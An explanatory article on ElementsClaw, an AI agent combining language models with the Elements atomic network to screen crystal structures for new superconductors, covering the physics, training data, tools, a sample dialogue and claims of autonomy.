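# How Alibaba's ElementsClaw agent searches for superconducting materials

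## What superconductors are and why they are hard to predict

ElementsClaw is an AI system that searches for new superconductors, which are materials that carry electric current without resistance and expel magnetic fields below a certain temperature. DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced it on 3 July 2026 with Renmin University of China and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. DAMO calls it the industry's first AI agent for this purpose, according to the South China Morning Post report *Can Alibaba’s AI transform superconducting materials discovery?* (Chang, 2026). The technical paper, *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026), reports that the system screened 2.4 million crystal structures and picked out 68,000 candidates, and that the team made and tested four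 new superconductors, the best of which superconducts only below 6.5 kelvin (about −267 °C). Researchers at Renmin and DAMO built the software, while a physics group at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences made and measured the samples.

Such a search is worth automating because nobody can work out on paper which combinations of elements will superconduct. Chang attributes this to the lack of a complete theoretical framework. Physicists have predicted a number of superconductors by calculation and then made them, so 赵 (2026) overstates the difficulty in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, a report in China Science Daily, by describing nearly a century in which researchers could only proceed by trial and error. The gap in the theory is narrower than Chang and 赵 suggest.

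### Zero resistance, expelled fields and critical temperature

In an ordinary metal, the electrons that carry a current scatter off impurities and vibrating atoms, and the energy they lose turns into heat. Cooling the metal weakens the vibrations, so the resistance falls gradually, but it never quite reaches zero. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that the resistance of mercury vanishes abruptly at about 4 kelvin. A current started in a closed loop of superconducting wire can keep circulating with no power source.

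The temperature below which a material superconducts is its critical temperature, or Tc. Aluminium has a Tc of about 1.2 kelvin, and lead has a Tc of about 7.2 kelvin. In a real sample, the resistance drops to zero over a range of temperatures, so a single measurement can yield both an onset temperature, where the drop starts, and a lower temperature, where the resistance reaches zero.

The other defining property of a superconductor is the Meissner effect, its expulsion of magnetic fields. Currents near the surface produce a field that cancels the external one inside the material. Laboratories test for this as well as for zero resistance because a single thin thread of superconducting impurity can short-circuit a sample and make all of it appear to have no resistance. If a sample expels the field from most of its volume, most of it must be superconducting.

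Most research in the field aims to raise Tc, because cooling is expensive. Tran, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics*, give a record of about 150 kelvin at or near ordinary pressure. Hydrogen-rich compounds have reached about 250 kelvin, but only at 100 to 200 gigapascals, or one to two million times atmospheric pressure. The long-standing goal is a material that superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Nobody had one when Tran and colleagues wrote in October 2025.

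### How electrons pair, and where the explanation stops

Superconductivity depends on electrons forming pairs, even though electrons repel one another. In 1957, John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how these pairs can form, in what is now called BCS theory. A metal crystal is a regular lattice of positive ions with electrons moving among them. A passing electron pulls the nearest ions slightly towards it, concentrating positive charge there. The ions are thousands of times heavier than the electron and respond slowly, so the extra positive charge remains after the electron has passed and attracts a second electron. The lattice vibration thus produces a weak attraction between two electrons that are never close together at the same moment.

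Below Tc, the electron pairs share a single quantum state. An impurity can scatter an electron out of that state only by breaking a pair, and a cold enough crystal has too little thermal energy for this to happen, so current flows without loss. As the crystal warms, thermal motion breaks more pairs, until none remain at Tc.

Tc in such a material is therefore higher when the vibrations are fast and when they interact strongly with electrons. Physicists express the strength of this interaction as a number called the electron–phonon coupling (λ). Light atoms vibrate fast, and Neil Ashcroft used roughly this reasoning in 2004 to argue that compounds dominated by hydrogen might superconduct at high temperatures. The searches he inspired led to the 250-kelvin records.

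In conventional superconductors, lattice vibrations pair the electrons. Tran and colleagues estimate that these materials make up only about a third of known superconductors. At ordinary pressure, the highest temperature at which any of them superconducts is about 39 kelvin, in magnesium diboride. Unconventional superconductors include the cuprates, which are layered copper oxides, and a family of iron-based compounds. Electrons pair in these too, but vibrations do not explain the pairing. Theorists have proposed dozens of other mechanisms, including fluctuations in the magnetic orientation of neighbouring electrons, but have not agreed on one. This is partly because electrons in a cuprate repel each other too strongly for theorists to use the simplification that makes ordinary metals tractable, which treats each electron as moving through the average effect of all the others.

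There is no complete theory for the cuprates and the iron-based compounds. Even if we know where every atom sits, no generally accepted calculation yields their Tc. For conventional superconductors, a physicist who knows the structure can compute λ and the vibration frequencies and put them into a formula that estimates Tc. But nobody can start from a target Tc of 50 kelvin and derive which elements to combine, in what proportions and in what arrangement. Someone has to propose a candidate first, usually from chemical intuition, then find its stable structure, and then estimate its Tc.

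This route has worked. Tran and colleagues count thousands of computed predictions over two decades. Laboratories have made and tested dozens of them, including the hydrides H3S and LaH10. But nearly all of this work has been at extreme pressure, and the reviewers caution that even there the theory may become inaccurate once λ passes a certain value. Different studies put that value anywhere from 0.4 to 3.7, and most of the published high-temperature predictions have a λ of at least 1.

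### What has to be known before anyone can calculate

A chemical formula gives the proportions of the elements but not how their atoms are arranged, which is called the crystal structure. Crystallographers describe this structure by a unit cell, the smallest block that fills space when repeated in all three directions, and the position of each atom inside it. One formula can have several structures, known as polymorphs. Carbon, for example, can be diamond or graphite. Vibrations and electron energies both depend on the structure, so Tc does too, and the formula alone is not enough to predict it. In the literature that Li and colleagues collected, two hexagonal forms of molybdenum nitride, both with the formula MoN, have measured critical temperatures of 5 and 13.8 kelvin.

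Many superconductors also have no perfectly repeating cell. Chemists often improve a material by doping it, which means replacing a fraction of one element with another, and the replacements land on sites more or less at random. In Mg0.9Al0.1B2, for example, aluminium occupies a tenth of the magnesium sites. Such crystals are called disordered, while an ordered crystal has one definite kind of atom at each site. Most software can handle only ordered crystals, and Li and colleagues use only the ordered ones from the database of superconductor structures.

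Physicists mostly use density functional theory (DFT) to calculate a material's properties from its structure. A full quantum-mechanical treatment would have to track how every electron's position depends on every other's, which is feasible only for the smallest systems. DFT instead uses the density of electrons at each point in space, which in principle determines the energy exactly. But nobody knows the exact form of the term that covers the subtler effects electrons have on each other, so every calculation approximates it. The usual approximations work well for most metals but fail for the cuprates and iron-based compounds. Li and colleagues list this among the limits of their own system, because its tools learn largely from DFT results.

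Computing a structure's energy this way is routine, but computing λ takes much more work because it requires finding how the electrons respond to each of many patterns of vibration. Tran and colleagues explain that the tolerable numerical errors are often orders of magnitude smaller than in standard DFT work. They add that calculations fine enough to give a stable answer may require too much computation, so people use coarser ones. The main set of computed λ values behind ElementsClaw covers 8,241 structures, while Li and colleagues wanted to screen 2.4 million.

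### Learning from examples instead

A neural network can reduce the computation needed. It is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, researchers give it examples with known answers and gradually adjust the parameters so that its outputs move closer to those answers. A network trained on crystals with known critical temperatures can then estimate the critical temperature of a crystal outside the training set. Li and colleagues report 28 hours of graphics-processor time for their 2.4 million crystals, or about 0.04 seconds per crystal.

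The network doesn't need a built-in theory of how electrons pair, but its estimates are only as good as the examples it learns from. They are least reliable for materials unlike any in the training set, which is a drawback when searching for new superconductors.

Large networks also need far more training examples than are available for superconductivity. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, in which engineers first train a network on a related task with plentiful data, then train it further on the small specialised set. The second stage can then build on general patterns from the first. Elements, the one-billion-parameter network behind ElementsClaw, was first trained on 125 million atomic structures of molecules and crystals. That stage required no data on superconductivity.

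A language model is also a neural network, trained on text to predict how a passage continues. With enough text and further training, it can summarise a paper, answer questions about it and write computer code. An agent is a language model connected to other software. The model generates a command, a program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to generate the next command. ElementsClaw is an agent whose software includes several fine-tuned versions of Elements. The language model processes papers and plans the work, while those versions of Elements make the numerical predictions.

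### How many superconductors are on record

SuperCon, the standard database in the field, has more than 33,000 records, according to Li and colleagues. Both news reports state that it has gathered only about 2,000 materials over decades, which is misleading because Li and colleagues' figure of 2,000 counts only ordered crystals.

SuperCon belongs to Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS), which compiled it from published measurements. The official guide, *MDR SuperCon Datasheet Readme Ver.2.0* (Ishii, 2024), lists well over a hundred fields for each entry. Several concern Tc alone: the temperature at which resistance reaches zero, the midpoint of the drop, the point where the drop begins, and a value from magnetic measurement. Another field gives the lowest temperature at which someone tested a material and found no superconductivity, so an entry need not be a superconductor.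 The guide also has fields for crystal symmetry and the dimensions of the unit cell, so SuperCon is more than the list of bare formulas it is commonly described as. But it has no field for the positions of the atoms, which a network like Elements needs.

Chen, Peng and colleagues tried to fix this with SuperCon3D, a dataset they presented in *Learning Superconductivity from Ordered and Disordered Material Structures* at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. They started from the roughly 33,000 SuperCon entries and removed duplicates and non-superconductors, which left 11,949. They then looked for each of these among 208,425 entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which gives full atomic positions. The *Supplementary Materials for Learning Superconductivity from Ordered and Disordered Material Structures* (2024) explain that one composition could fit several structures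 (polymorphs), so the team used symmetry and cell dimensions from the literature to choose between them. After adding some hydrogen-rich superconductors from separate papers, they had 1,578 entries with both a structure and a measured Tc. More than six in seven of the superconductors they began with were dropped because they had no reliable match.

(Li and colleagues describe the structures in SuperCon3D as calculated ones from another database, the Materials Project. The account by Chen and colleagues, who built the set, is the one to follow here. Two people, Rui Jiao and Wenbing Huang, are authors of both papers.)

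Some of those 1,578 entries are disordered, and excluding them reduces the number further. *Siamese Foundation Models for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2025), which also used the SuperCon data, reports 1,017 ordered superconductors with a structure and another 748 without one. The total of 1,765 is probably the source of "about 2,000". If 11,949 is the better count of known superconductors, 2,000 is too low by a factor of about six. But 11,949 may overstate the number of distinct materials, because doping the same parent compound to ten different levels can produce ten formulas. The figure of 2,000 is if anything too high as an estimate of the clean data available for training a network on ordered crystals.

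The examples are also unevenly distributed across families of superconductors. The most common elements in SuperCon3D are oxygen, copper, lanthanum, barium and yttrium, the ingredients of the cuprates, so a network trained on it would get many examples from the family that theory explains worst. The underlying SuperCon records also contain mistakes. NIMS does not guarantee their quality, and Li and colleagues report redundant entries and wrong labels as well as the missing structures. They used SuperCon only for auxiliary checks and trained their predictor of critical temperature on calculated values instead.

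## How the agent combines language models with numerical tools

ElementsClaw combines language models with Elements, which takes the types and positions of atoms and returns numbers. Much laboratory knowledge about superconductors is in journal articles and not in any database, and Elements cannot read articles. Language models can, but they cannot dependably calculate an energy from a list of coordinates. The agent also uses its language models to judge whether a laboratory could make a compound.

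Li and colleagues present combining language models with numerical tools as a way to solve what they call the decision problem. Existing programs can propose millions of crystals, but a laboratory can make only a few of them. Choosing well requires weighing a predicted Tc against other kinds of facts, such as whether another group already measured the compound in the 1970s or whether making it takes a high-pressure press.

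### The tools and the framework underneath

Elements has four fine-tuned versions. Elements-T predicts Tc and related properties from a crystal structure. Elements-C scores how likely the structure is to superconduct, from 0 to 1. Elements-E predicts formation energy, which the agent uses to judge stability. Elements-G proposes a structure for a chemical formula.

The agent also uses open-source packages unrelated to Elements, including pymatgen and matminer. Pymatgen, a Python library for handling crystal structures, compares a compound's energy with those of competing compounds. Matminer turns a chemical formula into a list of numbers describing its elements. The agent can also query the Materials Project, a public database of computed material properties, for facts about known compounds.

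To judge feasibility, a language model searches the literature for the conditions under which chemists made a compound, then compares them with limits that the team wrote into its instructions. For example, the temperature limit is 3,000 °C for melting in an electric arc and 1,200 °C for heating in a sealed quartz tube. Anything that needs more than 5 gigapascals of pressure fails. Compounds of beryllium, mercury or thallium count as toxic.

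OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, connects the language model to these tools. It is a general-purpose assistant popular in China, where nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters one Friday in March to get it installed on their laptops, Fortune (2026) reports. According to Fudan University's *Interprets the Vision and Governance of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), it runs on the user's own computer and stays available in the background. In the set-up guide in *OpenClawPi*, a library of robot functions for OpenClaw, the user picks a language model, a chat application and a web search provider, then tells the agent in plain words to learn a skill.

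A skill is a set of written instructions for a task, often with code attached, which the language model reads when the task comes up. Learning a skill only gives the model more text to work from and does not change its parameters.

OpenClaw contains no materials science, so other groups can build on it for other fields. *RTL-CLAW* (Yu, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a chip-design system that attaches specialist software to OpenClaw through plugins. The tools, the skills that call them and the prompts for reading papers are specific to ElementsClaw.

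### Four stages

The search starts with about 72,000 crystal structures. They come from the Materials Platform for Data Science (MPDS), which holds laboratory-measured structures, and a collection of compounds with a kagome lattice, a pattern of corner-sharing triangles. Elements-T predicts a Tc above 4 kelvin for 1,524 of these structures. Language models then review the literature on those 1,524, and after human checks the team classifies 158 as superconductors, 385 as non-superconductors and 981 as lacking decisive evidence.

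The second stage trains Elements-C on the 543 compounds with a known answer. The third stage applies Elements-C to the other 981 and looks for elements that recur among the high-scoring compounds. This led to two chemical systems, hafnium–zirconium–rhenium and zirconium–vanadium–rhenium. A system is all the compounds that a given set of elements can form. In the last stage, the agent and the team choose compounds within those systems for the laboratory to make.

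After getting the first laboratory results, the team applied Elements-T and Elements-C to the 2.4 million stable crystals in Elements' own training data and got the 68,000 candidates. According to Li and colleagues, only one of the four headline superconductors, Zr3ScRe8, came from this screening, though it has the highest Tc of the four.

### The two stored procedures

ElementsClaw has two main skills for deciding whether something superconducts, and which one applies depends on what the user supplies.

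If the user supplies a crystal structure, the agent runs Elements-T for the Tc and Elements-C for the score. A predicted Tc above 4 kelvin together with a score above 0.5 makes the material a "high-confidence superconductor". That label is generous, because 0.5 is the point at which the classifier rates the two answers as equally likely. The agent also computes a formation energy, but the rule for the verdict doesn't use it. (Li and colleagues assign this calculation to Elements-G, the structure generator. They presumably mean Elements-E.)

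If the user supplies only a formula, Elements-G first has to generate a structure. Elements-E then checks whether the compound is likely to be stable, and there are two conditions:

- The formation energy must be below 0. This is the compound's energy relative to its pure elements, so a negative value means that the elements release energy when they combine.
- The energy above hull must be below 0.05 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A compound can be more stable than its pure elements and still release energy by splitting into other compounds, and this number measures how much.

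The second limit is slightly above zero because predicted energies contain errors, and because chemists make many compounds that are slightly unstable according to calculations. Only structures that meet both conditions go on to Elements-T and Elements-C.

The two routes differ greatly in speed. For the compound Zr2VRe3, Li and colleagues report less than 2 seconds for Elements-T, Elements-C and Elements-E together, about 5 minutes for Elements-G to generate the structure, and about 2 days for standard DFT. Generating 2.4 million structures one after another at 5 minutes each would take roughly 23 years, so screening on that scale is practical only for crystals whose structures are already on file.

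### A known structure: Hf21Re25

Hf21Re25, a compound of hafnium and rhenium, entered the search as a measured structure from MPDS. Elements-T predicted a Tc of 6.91 kelvin, and after the literature search the compound remained among the 981 unverified crystals. Li and colleagues print the conversation in which it was selected from that group.

The user first asks the agent to run Elements-C on all 981 crystals. The agent runs it, saves the scores to a file and reports that 314 crystals are classified as superconducting. The user then asks for promising systems to explore and a map made with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat plot. The agent uses matminer to compute numerical descriptions of the 981 formulas, draws the map and counts the elements in the region where high-scoring crystals cluster. Zirconium appears 37 times and boron 36, and the agent suggests looking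 into zirconium.

Next the user asks which element gives the highest average score when combined with zirconium. The agent answers rhenium and calls the pair the most promising direction for discovery. But the average for rhenium covers only two compounds, Zr2VRe3 and Zr21Re25, and the average for sulphur, which ranks second, covers only one.

The user's next message is a long list of exclusions, which the agent applies in order:

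| Filter | Crystals left |
|---|---|
| On the superconducting side according to Elements-C | 314 |
| Not already known as a superconductor or non-superconductor | 273 |
| Not in the training set | 246 |
| No radioactive or toxic elements | 166 |
| Formula agrees with the official one (MPDS entries) | 146 |
| Not a high-temperature or high-pressure form | 139 |
| Not purely theoretical or difficult to make | 139 |
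| Present in the Materials Project, and observed or stable | 53 |

The biggest cut, from 139 to 53, came from looking compounds up in an existing database. The filter for compounds that are difficult to make removed nothing. Zr21Re25 passed it, but the team later chose not to make that compound because it is known to be difficult to synthesise. Oddly, the first exclusion also found 41 known materials among crystals that the literature search had just filed as unverified. This check may have used the formula alone, while the literature search required the exact structure.

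Finally, the user tells the agent to keep only materials with zirconium or rhenium and to name the three with the highest scores. Of the fourteen that qualify, Hf21Re25 and Zr2VRe3 both score 0.986, and Zr21Re25 scores 0.984. The laboratory later made the first two.

The restriction to zirconium and rhenium did not change this result. Li and colleagues list the scores of all 53 remaining candidates, and the same three compounds score highest, so sorting the list by score would have found them without the map or the count of elements. The map and the count mattered more in the fourth stage, where they helped decide which systems to explore.

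### A bare formula: HfZrRe4

HfZrRe4, which was in neither of the starting collections, came from a grid of formulas in which the agent varied the numbers of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium atoms while keeping the total at 12. Of these formulas, 55 contain all three elements, and HfZrRe4 is the one with two hafnium, two zirconium and eight rhenium atoms.

Elements-G generates a crystal from these proportions, starting with noise and adjusting the atoms and the cell step by step. Elements-E predicts its formation energy. The agent then retrieves the known compounds of the same elements, and pymatgen works out which combination of them would have the lowest energy at the same overall composition. One possible combination is an equal mixture of HfRe2 and ZrRe2, two known compounds that together contain the same atoms as HfZrRe4. If the best combination were lower in energy than the generated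 crystal by 0.05 eV per atom or more, the query would end.

HfZrRe, which has equal parts of the three metals, failed that step because its predicted energy above hull was more than 0.1 eV per atom. HfZrRe4 passed and went on to Elements-T, with the same 4-kelvin threshold, and to Elements-C. The agent selected it along with two neighbours on the grid, HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8. The laboratory made all three and also tried to make HfZrRe, to test the prediction that it would be unstable.

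### How autonomous the agent is

In its headline about the July announcement, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) said that AI had "autonomously discovered" four new superconducting materials. The team's abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference, *ElementsClaw* (2026), describes the system as "autonomously orchestrated". Li and colleagues are more careful in parts of the full paper, where they write that the agent plans and acts "in response to user instructions" and that human oversight and prompting run through the entire process. They add that each printed dialogue is a representative example and that the real work took many more turns.

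The agent can fairly be called autonomous within a single request. The user asks for a map of the candidates, and the agent works out which package to call, how to describe each formula numerically and what to count. A physicist who doesn't program could do a good deal of work this way. The agent also suggested looking at zirconium.

People directed the agent between requests. In the printed dialogue, the user supplied every exclusion and decided which question to ask next. People also checked by hand every compound that the language model had labelled a superconductor. The kagome collection may even have come from the physicists who made the samples, since its authors include an L. Wang and an S. Jin, and Lihong Wang did the laboratory work under Shifeng Jin.

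Human choices mattered most for Zr3ScRe8. Li and colleagues had a list of 68,000 candidates, far too many for any laboratory, so they narrowed it with two criteria drawn from the compounds they had already made. The new material had to keep the same rhenium-rich hexagonal framework, and the substitution had to leave the rhenium atoms in place. From the resulting short list of close relatives, they chose Zr3ScRe8 as the main target because it had the highest predicted Tc in the zirconium–scandium–rhenium family. The tools supplied the predictions, but the team describes using ordinary chemical reasoning themselves to stay close to a structure that had just worked.

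No robot took part in the synthesis. The physicists weighed the metals, melted them, and measured the products with standard laboratory equipment.

### What "self-evolution" refers to

The "self-evolution" that Li and colleagues attribute to ElementsClaw is the second stage of the search, though the term suggests an agent that rewrites or improves itself. Language models extract labels from papers, people check them, and Elements is fine-tuned again on the 158 superconductors and 385 non-superconductors. This produces Elements-C, which the agent can then call like any other tool. The parameters of the language models, Elements-T, Elements-E and Elements-G don't change.

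This is ordinary supervised training on labels that a language model helped to collect. The labels are still useful because 66 of the 158 superconductors are missing from SuperCon3D. But it isn't clear how much of the training the agent did itself. According to the paper's main text, ElementsClaw created the classifier, while the author contributions statement credits Mingze Li, Yu Rong and Songyou Li with the training.

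Li and colleagues write that the agent "continuously" produces new predictive tools, but they report running the process only once, to produce Elements-C. A second round could have used the laboratory's results. For example, Zr2VRe3 had one of the two highest scores among the 53 candidates but failed to show bulk superconductivity, which makes it a useful training example for a classifier. They do not describe retraining Elements-C on it.

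The researchers expect the same method to work for other materials if someone gives the agent different literature to read. Huang Wenbing of Renmin University, one of the senior authors, gave solid-state battery electrolytes and catalysts as examples in ifeng's report. The paper demonstrates the method only on superconductors.

### Whether an agent was needed

A fixed script could call the same tools in the same order, but Li and colleagues don't report comparing their agent with one. Their benchmarks compare Elements with other neural networks, and the supplement's closing discussion covers the design of the network and the structure generator.

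Much of the work looks easy to script. Both stored procedures are short chains of calculations with fixed thresholds, and screening the 2.4 million crystals repeats two predictions for each one. The paper-reading step uses two standard prompts and returns the same seven fields for every compound. A script would still need a language model to read the papers, but not to plan any of the work.

The agent has the advantage when a request is new, because nobody has to write a program in advance to find, for example, which element scores best alongside zirconium. This advantage could be measured by giving the same tools to a researcher who writes the code by hand, then comparing the hours spent and the compounds chosen. The speed-up from 2 days to 2 seconds doesn't measure it, because that comes from replacing DFT with a neural network and would be the same without the agent.

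## The atomic model behind the tools

ElementsClaw uses a neural network called Elements in place of DFT. The network's input is the element and position of each atom, plus the edges of the unit cell if the atoms form a crystal. Two of the four tools made from it, which assess stability and generate structures, perform tasks similar to those in its general training before fine-tuning. The other two predict superconductivity, which was not part of that general training.

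### From a crystal to a graph

One unit cell and the rule for repeating it fully describe a perfect crystal. Elements turns this description into a graph, in which the points are atoms and the lines, called edges, join atoms within 12 ångströms (Å) of each other. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms in a metal sit roughly 3 Å apart. The program also looks in the 26 copies of the cell that surround the original, so an edge can join an atom near one face to an atom in the next cell. Each edge records the distance and direction between its two atoms.

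Li and colleagues limit edges to atoms within 12 Å and cap the number of neighbours at 20. In a dense metal such as HfZrRe4, a sphere of 12 Å radius holds about 400 atoms, so the cap excludes most of them. If the program keeps the nearest ones, as such programs normally do, an atom in HfZrRe4 has edges only to atoms within about 4.5 Å. The full 12 Å matters for loosely packed structures and small molecules.

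Each atom also has three edges that connect it to its own copies, one cell away along each of the three cell directions. These edges give the network the cell's size and shape directly. Ordinary edges may not capture this when the cell is large, because an atom's nearest copy can lie beyond its 20 neighbours.

The network has 12 layers. Each atom starts as a set of numbers that depends on its element and its immediate surroundings. Each layer updates every atom's numbers using those of its neighbours, so after two layers they also reflect the neighbours' neighbours. Some neighbours count more than others, and the weighting scheme, called attention, comes from the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. After the last layer, small output networks called heads turn the numbers into predictions. The energy head, for example, produces one value per atom and adds them up,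 so doubling the cell doubles the predicted energy.

### Why the outputs must respect rotation

Rotating a crystal changes the coordinates of every atom but not the crystal's energy or its Tc, so these two quantities are called invariant. The force on an atom is a vector that rotates with the crystal, which makes it equivariant. An ordinary neural network has neither property built in. It could predict different energies for the same crystal in two orientations, and it would need many rotated copies of each training example to learn that the energies are equal.

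A simple way to get invariance is to give the network only distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change. Li and colleagues argue that this loses information about direction. They instead built on EquiformerV2, whose internal numbers come in groups that change in a known way when the atoms are rotated. A group of degree *l* has 2*l* + 1 numbers: degree 0 is a plain number, degree 1 is an arrow with three components, and higher degrees describe finer patterns. Suppose one atom has one neighbour on each of two opposite sides and another has neighbours spread evenly all around it. Their degree 1 numbers are the same, because the arrows to the neighbours cancel in both cases, but their degree 2 numbers differ. Elements uses 200 sets of these groups, each covering degrees 0 to 4, so it describes each atom with 5,000 numbers.

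Combining directional features at high degrees takes a lot of computation. According to *EquiformerV3* (2026), which presents the successor to this network, this kept the first Equiformer to low degrees and limited what it could express. *EquiformerV2* (Liao, Wood and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation by rotating each edge onto a fixed axis, combining the features there, where most of the terms vanish, and rotating the result back. The computation then grows with the third power of the maximum degree instead of the sixth. On a large dataset of molecules on catalyst surfaces, EquiformerV2 beat the previous best by up to 9% on forces and 4% on energies.

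Li and colleagues changed one step, which loosens the symmetry. Every layer has to apply a nonlinear function, but applying one directly to an arrow's components would stop the arrow from turning correctly with the input. The network therefore converts the directional features into values at points on a sphere, applies the function at each point and converts back. The standard version uses 324 points, while Elements uses four, all in one plane. Li and colleagues say an exact conversion at degree 4 would need a grid of about 10 by 10, but they kept the coarse grid because it worked. In a small test model, it reduced memory from 10.9 to 7.4 gigabytes and training time from 11.7 to 9.8 hours, with a slightly lower error. They don't report how much a prediction shifts when the input is rotated, which would be easy to check.

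### Two kinds of training data

The general training set contains 125.21 million structures, of which 85.1% are crystals and the rest are molecules. It covers nearly every element except the heavy radioactive ones. Li and colleagues divide it into stable and unstable structures:

| | Crystals | Molecules | What comes with each structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5.75 million | 4.16 million | Nothing further |
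| Unstable | 100.8 million | 14.5 million | Energy and forces from DFT |

All the unstable crystals come from OMat24, a dataset that Meta released in 2024 and that supplies four-fifths of the whole collection. Meta's researchers made many of these structures by randomly shifting the atoms and distorting the cell of a crystal at rest. Others are snapshots from simulations of moving atoms, or intermediate steps on the way to a stable arrangement. Two-thirds of the unstable molecules come from simulations of about 10,000 chemical reactions, at points where bonds were breaking or forming.

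"Stable" mainly means that the atoms are at rest. For some source databases, Li and colleagues kept structures with an energy above hull of up to 0.08 eV per atom. For others, they checked only that the forces on the atoms were close to zero. A crystal can pass the force test and still release energy by splitting into other compounds, as a ball can rest in a hollow halfway up a hill.

### Two training tasks

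For stable structures, the network is trained to remove noise. The training program shifts every atom by a random amount, typically about 0.3 Å in each direction, and distorts the cell in a similar way. The network receives only the distorted structure and has to predict the shifts, which requires learning which distances and arrangements are normal for each combination of elements. Because the original structure serves as the answer, training needs no computed labels and can use millions of structures from databases with incompatible energies. This ability to remove noise later becomes the core of the structure generator.

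For unstable structures, the network predicts the energy and the force on each atom. Forces show how the energy changes as each atom moves, and they provide far more information than the energy alone: a 20-atom cell has one energy but 60 force components. A network trained only on atoms at rest would learn where the energy minima are but not how steeply the energy rises around them. Li and colleagues gave forces a weight of 20 in training, compared with 5 for energies and 1 for each noise task. They used separate energy heads for molecules and crystals, whose energies follow different scales, but a single force head for both.

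The noise task is an established way to improve networks of this type. *Generalizing Denoising to Non-Equilibrium Structures Improves Equivariant Force Fields* (2024) extends it to structures that are not in equilibrium, but Li and colleagues use it only on stable ones.

### What the training cost and which choices mattered

The general stage took 286 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 760 processor-days, and went through the collection twice. According to *DPA4 Tops Matbench Discovery*, a post by DeepModeling, which develops a rival atomic model, eSEN, an earlier leader in the field, took over 300 processor-days, and DeepModeling's own model matched it after one day on a single consumer graphics card. In a later comparison by DeepModeling (2026), a version of that model with 25 million parameters had lower energy and force errors on a set of unfamiliar molecular compositions than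 one with 1.4 billion. Neither comparison included Elements, but a group starting today would probably not need a billion parameters to get similar accuracy on energies and forces.

Li and colleagues tested their design choices one at a time on a small version of Elements with 28 million parameters, usually trained on half a million crystals. Two changes produced the clearest gains. Including edges that join atoms to their own copies cut the error on the noise task by about 11%, and adding stable crystals to the training data cut the energy error by about as much. Adding molecules alone cut the energy error by only 2%. Some of the benefit of the extra stable crystals may come from having more training examples.

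Li and colleagues also added what they call long-range connections, which feed each atom's starting numbers back in at the last two layers. ("Long-range" refers to the distance between layers, not between atoms.) This reduced the error by 1.6%, from 0.02197 to 0.02161 eV. They call the drop "precipitous" in the supplement, but an effect of this size could be chance, since reducing the grid from 18 by 18 points to 12 by 12 raised the error by almost as much.

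With the training data held fixed, enlarging the network from 28 million to 544 million parameters cut the error from 0.0216 eV to 0.0134 eV. The fitted curves imply that each doubling of the parameters cuts the error by about 11%, and each doubling of the training data by about 30%. Li and colleagues see no sign that the gains from more data are running out, but in their own measurements, going from 250,000 to 500,000 structures cut the error by 42%, while going from 500,000 to one million cut it by only 16%. The full training set is 125 times larger than the largest of these samples, so the experiments don't show how much of it Elements needed.

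A test on band gaps gives stronger evidence that the general stage helps. A band gap is the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current, and metals have none. Without general training, the billion-parameter network had an average error of 0.21 eV, only slightly better than the 0.24 eV of the 28-million-parameter version and worse than most older models. With general training, its error was 0.09 eV, compared with 0.127 eV for the best competing model. For this property at least, general training mattered much more than the network's size.

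### Elements-E and the convex hull

Elements-E predicts formation energy, a compound's energy per atom relative to its pure elements. Li and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Elements on about 12 million DFT structures. One reason for this extra training is that the energies in OMat24 aren't fully consistent with those in the Materials Project, because the two used different technical settings. Such an offset can make comparisons between compounds from different datasets unreliable, even if it doesn't affect comparisons within one dataset.

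The agent also needs the energy above hull, which compares a compound's energy with that of mixtures of competing compounds. For two elements, each known compound can be plotted as a point on a chart, with composition along the bottom and formation energy on the vertical axis. The convex hull is the lower boundary of these points, like a string pulled tight underneath them. Compounds on the hull are stable, and the hull gives the lowest energy available at every composition in between. A compound's energy above hull is its vertical distance from this boundary. With three elements, the bottom of the chart becomes a triangle and the hull becomes a surface.

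To use invented energies, suppose HfRe2 and ZrRe2 are both on the hull, at −0.40 and −0.30 eV per atom. One unit of each together contain the same atoms as HfZrRe4, and each unit has three atoms, so the mixture's energy is the average, −0.35. If Elements-E predicts −0.32 for HfZrRe4, the compound is 0.03 above the hull and passes the agent's limit of 0.05. If it predicts −0.24, the compound is 0.11 above the hull and fails, even though its formation energy is well below zero. HfZr3Re8 would be compared with −0.325, because its mixture has three units of ZrRe2 for each unit of HfRe2.

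Whether a candidate passes depends on which competitors the program compares it with. Suppose another arrangement of the same atoms exists at −0.38 but nobody has recorded it. Adding it would lower the hull at that composition from −0.35 to −0.38, and the candidate at −0.32 would be 0.06 above the hull and fail. A missing competitor can only make a compound look more stable than it is. Li and colleagues take the competitors from their "filtered comprehensive superconductor dataset", but don't list its contents. If it leaves out compounds that don't superconduct, some predicted stabilities will be too favourable.

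An error in a model's predicted formation energy passes unchanged into the energy above hull when the energies of competing materials come from DFT, according to Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*, the guide to a public ranking of atomic models. If the model also predicts those energies, part of any consistent error cancels. Li and colleagues don't specify which applies to Elements-E. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) set up the ranking partly because a good score on formation energy had turned out to be a poor indicator of how well a model predicts stability. Even an accurate model can let through many unstable crystals if their energies lie close to the limit.

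The accuracy of Elements-E is hard to judge because the supplement gives no test results for it. The omission is odd, since Li and colleagues describe in detail how they trained the model on data from which the compilers had removed anything resembling the test crystals in the Matbench Discovery ranking. NCCR MARVEL's *A new reference model for machine-learning–driven materials discovery* (2026) compares the ranking's standing in materials science with that of ImageNet, the classic test of image recognition. Elements was not among the 49 models in the ranking in late November 2026.

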